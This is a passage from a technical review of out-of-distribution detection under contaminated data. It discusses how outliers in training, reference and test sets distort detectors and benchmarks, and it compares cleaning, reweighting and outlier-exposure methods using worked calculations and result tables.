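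Low scores can also arise without an adversary. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) derives a similar result and warns that the false-alarm rate can exceed α if outliers contaminate the data used to train the score. For example, a network that has learned to classify house numbers as cats would give low scores to the house numbers in the reference set. Such contamination does not always push the false-alarm rate above α. In Bashari and colleagues' experiments, the rate stayed below the target even though they contaminated the training data at the same rate as the reference set.

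Removing the highest-scoring images from a reference set of n images also removes some unusual ID images. If the score were no better than chance, removing the top 3% and then flagging 5% of the rest would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 7.9%. In the Label-Trim procedure, a person inspects the m highest-scoring images and removes only the actual outliers. Bashari and colleagues, who proposed it, prove that the false-alarm rate then stays close to the target α if m is at most α(n + 1) and the remaining outliers still tend to score high. Inspecting 50 images at α = 0.01 therefore requires a reference set of at least 4,999.

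They tested this with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and six sources of outliers, including house numbers, textures and CIFAR-100. The table gives the results at α = 0.01, with the number of outliers caught relative to an uncleaned reference set:

| Reference set | False alarms, 1% contaminated | False alarms, 5% contaminated | Outliers caught, 1% contaminated | Outliers caught, 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
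| Uncleaned | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest scores removed | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 images inspected | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

At 5% contamination, the detector caught only about half as many outliers with the uncleaned set as with a perfectly clean one. Inspecting 50 images recovered most of the difference. Removing the highest scores without inspection seems to catch far more outliers only because it flags 3.6% of ID images instead of 1%.

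A few dozen checked images may be enough to fit a simple detector, as Sohn and colleagues found, but setting a strict threshold takes many more. If we check 50 randomly chosen images and keep only the ID ones, the p-value can be no smaller than 1/51, or about 0.02, so at α = 0.01 the detector can never flag anything.

### Test sets that contain ID images

Errors in the test set don't change the detector, only what people believe about it. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of twelve OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k and looked for objects from its thousand classes:

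| OOD test set | Share of ID images |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to categories that overlap with an ID class, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others contain an ID object by accident, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky.

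If exactly half of an OOD test set consists of typical ID images, a perfect detector ranks all the real OOD images correctly against the ID test images, but ranks the mislabelled ones correctly only half the time. Its measured AUROC is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Its measured FPR95 is 47.5%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of the mislabelled images, which make up half of the OOD set.

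Misplaced ID images are often atypical, however, which can reverse the ranking of two models. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a Vision Transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, which counted as an error because the image came from an OOD set. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, and its low confidence counted as correct. In a hypothetical case, the stronger model has an AUROC of 0.95 on real OOD images and 0.50 on misplaced ID images, and the weaker one has 0.85 and 0.70. On a test set with half of each, the stronger model would score 0.725 and the weaker one 0.775.

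The errors also affect the comparison of MSP with Mahalanobis distance. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from the Species sample, a Vision Transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. For Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contamination had therefore made Mahalanobis distance look about seven points worse, relative to MSP, than it was.

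As a replacement, they built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes, and checked every image themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images, as another manually curated set. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance with a pre-trained Vision Transformer was the best detector, but it often did worse with other networks. Relative Mahalanobis distance improved on MSP more consistently.

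Bitterwolf and colleagues examined only test sets for ImageNet-1k, but smaller benchmarks may have the same problem. The TinyImageNet crops that often serve as OOD images for CIFAR-10 come from ImageNet, which has many classes of dogs and cats, and CIFAR-10 has a class for each. In an experiment on training contamination, ID images labelled as OOD in the test set would make the damage look smaller than it is. If training outliers lowered a detector's true AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, but half of the OOD test images were really typical ID images, the measured AUROC would fall only from 0.725 to 0.675.

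## Can the outliers be found and removed, or the detector trained around them?

The cleaning methods described so far need a trusted source besides the contaminated data, such as a clean labelled set or a person who inspects images. An engineer who has only the training set needs a detector to find the likely outliers, and that detector was usually trained on the same contaminated images.

### What a filter leaves behind

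If a training set of 10,000 images contains 500 outliers, its contamination rate ε is 0.05. A filter that catches 80% of the outliers and wrongly removes 5% of the ID images would delete 400 outliers and 475 ID images, leaving 100 outliers among 9,125 images. The contamination rate would fall from 5% to 1.1%, but more than half of the deleted images would be ID images, because the original set had 19 of them for every outlier.

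In general, if the filter catches a share c of the outliers and removes a share r of the ID images, the new contamination rate is

ε′ = ε(1 − c) / [ε(1 − c) + (1 − ε)(1 − r)].

A rate of 1.1% may still be too high. In the earlier calculation for Mahalanobis distance in 512 dimensions, a tight cluster making up 1% of the training data lowered AUROC from 0.91 to 0.80. A second pass would cut the remaining 100 outliers to 20 if c stayed at 80%. But these 100 survived the first pass because their scores were the most like those of normal data, so the filter will probably catch a smaller share of them.

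Contamination also lowers c. If a cluster of outliers makes up 10% of the images in the same calculation, the outliers score only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than ID images. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of images would then remove about 14% of the outliers and lower the contamination rate from 10% to 9.5%. With a detector fitted to clean data, the same rule would remove about 61% of the outliers and lower the rate to 4.3%.

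A damaged detector tends to miss the outliers that damaged it. Suppose the 500 outliers consist of 300 house numbers, which the network has learned to treat as familiar, and 200 unrelated pictures. If the filter removes 20% of the house numbers and 90% of the unrelated pictures, outliers fall from 5% to 2.8% of the training data, but house numbers fall only from 3.0% to 2.6%.

The filter can also remove rare genuine images. Suppose the 9,500 ID images include 100 seaplanes, and the filter removes 60 of them. The average removal rate for ID images can still be 5%, so the loss is easy to miss. After retraining with only 40 seaplanes, the network will probably give seaplanes even more OOD-like scores, and another pass may remove the rest. If the engineer applies the same filter to the ID test images, the AUROC won't reveal the loss, because the seaplanes will be missing there too.

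### Weights instead of deletions

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, kept every image but gave suspicious ones less influence. They train a detector as usual, compute an OOD score s_i for each training image (high means OOD), and multiply that image's loss in the next round by

w_i = 1 / (1 + exp(a(s_i − m))),

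where m is the median score. Then they score the images again, update the weights and repeat. The steepness a is 4 divided by the distance from m to the lowest or the highest score, whichever is closer. If the scores run from 0 to 10 with a median of 1, then a = 4. An image that scores 0 gets a weight of 0.98, one at the median gets 0.5, and one that scores 2 gets only 0.02.

*Beyond Clean Training Data* objects that using the median amounts to assuming that half the training set is contaminated. The objection is partly right. The method doesn't estimate a contamination rate of 50%, but it always gives half of the images a weight below 0.5. In the example with 500 outliers among 10,000 images, that half includes about 4,500 ID images. When the scores have a long upper tail, as in the numerical example, many of these weights can be close to zero.

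The other difficulty is deciding when to stop. Kim and colleagues count how many images move from one half of the ranking to the other between rounds, and keep the model from the round with the fewest moves. On average, this rule achieved 58.7% of the improvement that the best round would have given, but the best round can't be identified without labeled outliers. At a 5% contamination rate, most images near the middle of the ranking are ID images, so their movements may provide little information about the outliers.

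The method worked much better on tables of measurements than on images. Its largest gain was on a heart-monitoring dataset, where it raised one detector's AUROC from 0.645 to 0.853. On two image datasets at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, it changed the AUROC of three detectors by between −0.010 and +0.022, and five of the 18 results got worse.

### A boundary that follows the estimated rate

Li, Kang and Kim keep the loop of training, scoring and reweighting, but choose the weights differently. Ideally, ID images would have a weight of 1 and outliers a weight of 0. Their framework splits the training images by OOD score using its current estimate of the contamination rate, so an estimate of 5% puts far fewer images on the OOD side than the median does. The weight falls smoothly from 1 to 0 instead of in a sharp step, because mistakes are most likely near the boundary. For example, with a logistic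 curve of steepness 12 and scores from 0 to 1, an image 0.2 below the boundary would have a weight of 0.92, and one 0.2 above it a weight of 0.08.

The weights also change gradually, all starting at 1 and reaching the final curve only at the end of training. If the change were linear, an image with a final weight of 0.08 would still have a weight of 0.54 halfway through. Li, Kang and Kim base this gradual schedule on the tendency of networks to learn simple, common patterns first. ID images dominate early training and early scores are unreliable, so strong weighting would bring little benefit at that stage. The median-based method applies its full weights as soon as the first round ends. A seaplane with a poor first score then has less chance to recover, because the network hardly trains on it.

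Training stops when the estimated contamination rate stops changing. This is simpler than counting moves in a ranking, but a stable estimate can be wrong. If the network confidently classifies all the house numbers as cats, the estimate could settle well below the true rate.

### Results before and after reweighting

The supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* gives results after contaminated training for only one classifier-based detector, Generalized ODIN. The table lists its AUROCs, and the last column shows how much of the drop in AUROC relative to clean training the framework recovered. The rival repair is the median-based method in the first four rows and Co-teaching, in which two networks select images for each other, in the last four.

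| ID set and outliers | Rate | Untreated | Rival repair | Li, Kang and Kim | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, EMNIST letters | 1% | 0.814 | 0.890 | 0.931 | 63% |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 1% | 0.802 | 0.886 | 0.951 | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA faces | 1% | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.657 | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA faces | 2% | 0.572 | 0.608 | 0.643 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 0.569 | 0.602 | 0.613 | 86% |
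| CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet | 1% | 0.533 | 0.582 | 0.604 | 88% |
| ImageNet-1k, iNaturalist | 1% | 0.604 | 0.635 | 0.648 | 90% |
| ImageNet-1k, OpenImage-O | 1% | 0.545 | 0.562 | 0.577 | 82% |

The framework recovered most of the loss in every row. On natural images, though, AUROC was at most 0.67 even with clean training data, so the repaired detectors are still weak. When the training data were clean, the framework changed AUROC by no more than 0.001 in the tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k, while the median-based method lowered it by up to 0.018. An engineer who only suspects contamination therefore seems to risk little by using the framework.

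The supplement lists only clean results for two other classifier-based detectors. On CIFAR-10 with CelebA faces, Energy (which scores images by the energy of their logits) reached 0.69, and ReAct (which caps unusually large features before scoring) reached 0.74. Li, Kang and Kim ran CSI, normally a contrastive method, on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With letters as the outliers, the framework raised CSI's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.947 at a 1% rate and from 0.812 to 0.924 at 2%. With faces, it raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.643 at 1% and from 0.571 to 0.626 at 2%.

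The supplement gives AUROCs at higher rates for only two detectors, both also built on variational autoencoders. DB scores images by a corrected likelihood, and VOS was designed to train on synthetic outliers. With MNIST digits and EMNIST letters, their AUROCs were:

| Contamination rate | DB, untreated | DB, reweighted | VOS, untreated | VOS, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.781 | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.960 |
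| 2% | 0.757 | 0.886 | 0.823 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.592 | 0.824 | 0.721 | 0.904 |
| 10% | 0.521 | 0.698 | 0.605 | 0.799 |

Both detectors had a clean AUROC of 1.00, so at 10% contamination the framework recovered 37% of DB's loss and 49% of VOS's. Hand counts in web datasets suggest contamination rates of 20% or more in bad cases, which is higher than any rate in these tests.

The results also come with a favourable choice of labels. Every training outlier carried a random ID label, so the framework may have time to reduce the outliers' weights before the network memorises them. If they all carried the label "cat", they could look familiar early on, and the framework would keep their weights near 1. The experiments leave this case untested, along with outliers that resemble the class whose label they carry. (DB, VOS and the version of CSI used here ignore class labels, so their results don't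 depend on this choice.)

### Using the suspects as negative examples

Deleting outliers or giving them low weights discards whatever a detector could learn from them. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tries to use that information by applying outlier exposure to images that the detector has marked as suspicious. The method needs one loss for normal images, L_n, and an opposite loss for outliers, L_a. For rotation prediction, L_n is the usual loss on the correct rotation, and L_a is lowest when the network gives all four rotations equal probability.

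In each training batch, the algorithm ranks the images by L_n − L_a and marks a fixed share with the highest values as outliers. It then takes a gradient step that reduces L_a on the marked images and L_n on the others. To allow for marking errors, a "soft" version uses an equal mixture of the two losses for marked images. The detector scores test images using only L_n, because new outliers may differ from those in the training set.

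A single view of three invented images illustrates both the idea and its weakness:

| Image | Probability of correct rotation / each wrong one | L_n | L_a | L_n − L_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.91 / 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.65 | −2.56 |
| Outlier, not yet learned | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.44 | −0.52 |
| House number, already learned | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.46 | −3.43 |

The algorithm would mark the first outlier before the car, but it would rank the house number as the most normal of the three images and train the network to orient it even better.

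Qiu and colleagues tested two detectors on one-class tasks with 10% outliers. One predicts rotations and shifts. The other, neural transformation learning, learns its own transformations and works on features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. "Iterative removal" uses an ensemble of one-class classifiers to delete suspects. The values are AUROCs:

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Untreated | Iterative removal | Latent outlier exposure | Soft version |
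|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shifts, CIFAR-10 | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Rotation and shifts, Fashion-MNIST | 0.937 | 0.888 | 0.896 | 0.914 | 0.912 |
| Learned transformations, CIFAR-10 | 0.957 | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Learned transformations, Fashion-MNIST | 0.947 | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.929 | 0.925 |

The first two rows use the prediction loss itself as the score and include clean training data, a comparison missing from the earlier experiments on rotation prediction. Contamination of 10% lowered the detector's performance by 0.042 on CIFAR-10 and 0.049 on Fashion-MNIST. Latent outlier exposure recovered about half of each drop, while deleting suspected outliers recovered much less.

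In that table, Qiu and colleagues gave the algorithm the true contamination rate. On CIFAR-10 with learned transformations, getting this rate wrong by five percentage points lowered the AUROC of the ordinary version by at most 1.4 points. But on surveillance video with 20% outliers, the soft version raised AUROC from 0.760 to 0.792 while the ordinary version reduced it to 0.596, so training against the wrong images can evidently be worse than doing nothing about the outliers.

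Li, Kang and Kim face the same risk with detectors designed to use negative examples, such as CSI and VOS, for which the weights range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. A negative weight reverses the gradient, so training increases the loss on a suspected outlier. The real outliers in the training set replace the synthetic ones that such detectors normally use. The weight is zero at the boundary, so doubtful images have little influence. But if a genuine image falls well past the boundary, training makes the network worse on it instead of only reducing its influence.

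### Comparing images with random samples

Likely outliers can be identified without training a network on the contaminated set. *Image Outlier Detection Without Training using RANSAC* (Tsai and Peng, 2023) presents RANSAC-NN, an algorithm that uses features from an existing network. It draws a random sample of images and measures how similar each image in the dataset is to its closest match in the sample. It repeats this many times and keeps each image's lowest similarity as its score. If at least one sample contains no outliers, every outlier gets a low score. A second stage refines the scores by sampling only from images that score above a threshold, which is gradually raised.

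If a fraction ε of the training images are outliers, a random sample of m images has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of containing none. At ε = 0.05 and m = 100, that probability is only 0.6%, but with 500 samples there is a 95% chance that at least one is free of outliers. Like the minimum covariance determinant, the method assumes that most of the images are ID.

It also assumes that all ID images are more similar to one another than to any outlier. This is less likely to hold when the set has several classes, because an image of a truck keeps a high value only if every sample contains a similar image. With ten equal classes, a sample of 100 almost always includes each class, and the chance that a given class is missing from any of the 500 samples is about 2%. With 100 classes, a given class is missing from 38% of such samples. Larger samples would fix that, but the probability that a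 sample of 1,000 contains no outliers is about 5 in 10²³.

An engineer could run the algorithm separately on the images under each label. This helps when the outliers are labelled at random, because each class then keeps a large majority of genuine images. It fails in the earlier example, where house numbers labelled "cat" outnumber the real cats. Tsai and Peng report that filtering contaminated sets with RANSAC-NN improved all the existing detectors they then trained. However, they studied one-class detection, where it is more reasonable to assume that the ID images are similar.

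### Estimating how many outliers there are

Several of these methods need a contamination rate, and the number of images that a filter flags is a poor estimate of it. In the opening example the filter flags 875 of 10,000 images, or 8.75%, although the true rate is 5%. If f is the flagged share, then

ε = (f − r) / (c − r).

With the correct values c = 0.80 and r = 0.05, this gives 5%. With the same data, wrongly setting r to 0.02 gives 8.7%, and wrongly setting c to 0.60 gives 6.8%. Measuring c requires images known to be outliers, and Geng and colleagues say that it is difficult to choose a threshold for unlabelled data because pure OOD samples are lacking.

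Liu, Zhou and colleagues likewise argue in *FlexUOD* (2025) that learning the best threshold is an ill-posed problem without prior knowledge of the scores, such as their distribution and how accurately they rank the images. Their method estimates the contamination rate by comparing the outputs of two scoring functions, one suited to low contamination and one to high, and then uses the function that suits the estimate. The choice of these two functions still relies on prior knowledge, so the estimate should be good only if they behave as expected on the new dataset.

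Li, Kang and Kim claim that accurately estimating the outlier rate is one of their framework's main results. The supplement reports normalised errors, apparently divided by 0.5, the largest rate they consider. If so, the estimates were off by at most 0.1 percentage points at a true rate of 1%, and by at most 0.8 percentage points at 5%.

These errors are surprisingly small for such weak detectors. After repair, Generalized ODIN had an AUROC of 0.657 on CIFAR-10 with 1% CelebA faces. If the ID and OOD scores were normally distributed with equal spread and overlapped enough to give that AUROC, an estimate of the outlier rate from 45,000 images would have a standard error of about 0.76 percentage points, even with both distributions known exactly. The reported error is about 0.05 points. Scores may separate much better on the training images than on the test images, because the framework has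 been pushing ID and OOD training images apart, but by the same calculation the training AUROC would have to exceed 0.9 to explain an error this small. An independent replication would be more useful here than results on another dataset.

### Features and models from elsewhere

A model trained on other data can avoid this circularity, because it hasn't learned from the outliers in this training set. The obvious candidate is CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and captions from the web, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. One could use it to compare each training image with the names of the ID classes and remove the images that match none.

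Li, Kang and Kim raise three objections to relying on CLIP for OOD detection. It needs too much computing power for small devices. Its accuracy varies widely between categories and is 0% for some. And it requires explicit class names, which a medical dataset with the single label "normal" doesn't provide.

The objection about computing power applies to running CLIP in the finished product. It matters much less if an engineer uses CLIP once to clean the training set and then trains a small network on what remains. Without class names, the engineer can't match images with text but can still compare image features with one another, as RANSAC-NN does. The objection about uneven accuracy is harder to answer. If CLIP recognises nine classes 95% of the time and the tenth never, its average accuracy is 85.5%, but a filter based on it could delete the tenth class altogether. Class names also don't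 settle whether a leopard belongs under "cat".

Pre-trained features don't protect a detector fitted on them from outliers in the training data. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, when nothing was done about the outliers, the detector with ImageNet features lost 0.044 AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 0.097 on Fashion-MNIST, more than the rotation detector trained from scratch on the same images. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 had started high enough to remain above the rotation detector's, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell below. Frozen features can also be poor in themselves, as in the earlier Vision Transformer test on CIFAR-100.

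Outside evidence can instead correct a detector after training. According to Paper Notes' *EPHAD*, a third-party summary, the method EPHAD leaves the contaminated detector unchanged and combines its output with evidence from CLIP or from a measure of local density. Exponential tilting multiplies the detector's estimate of how likely an image is by an exponential function of the evidence, which is the same as adding a weighted second score on a logarithmic scale. The summary reports consistent improvements on eight image datasets and 26 tabular ones. The approach can help with house numbers only if the added score is right where the detector is wrong, and a local density computed on the same contaminated set might repeat the detector's mistake.

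Other recent results are encouraging but less direct. Yang et al. (2025), in *A CLIP-Powered Framework for Robust and Generalizable Data Selection*, report that selecting training data with CLIP removed noisy or damaged samples and gave higher performance with less data. However, the experiments with noisy labels showed that better performance doesn't guarantee better OOD detection. *ANTS* (2026) reports a test in which the outlier examples were contaminated, rather than the training set. Its detector compares images with text about things outside the ID classes and uses a collection of supposed OOD images as negatives. As the share of ID images in that collection rose from 10% to 90%, the detector's AUROC on outliers very unlike the ID classes fell only from 0.961 to 0.936.

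Fine-tuning a vision-language model on the contaminated data can make the process circular again, because a model that picks its own training samples reinforces its own errors. *Screening, Rectifying, and Re-Screening* identifies this self-confirmation bias as an open problem when vision-language models learn from noisy labels. It proposes having a second vision-language model check the selection, which should work to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.
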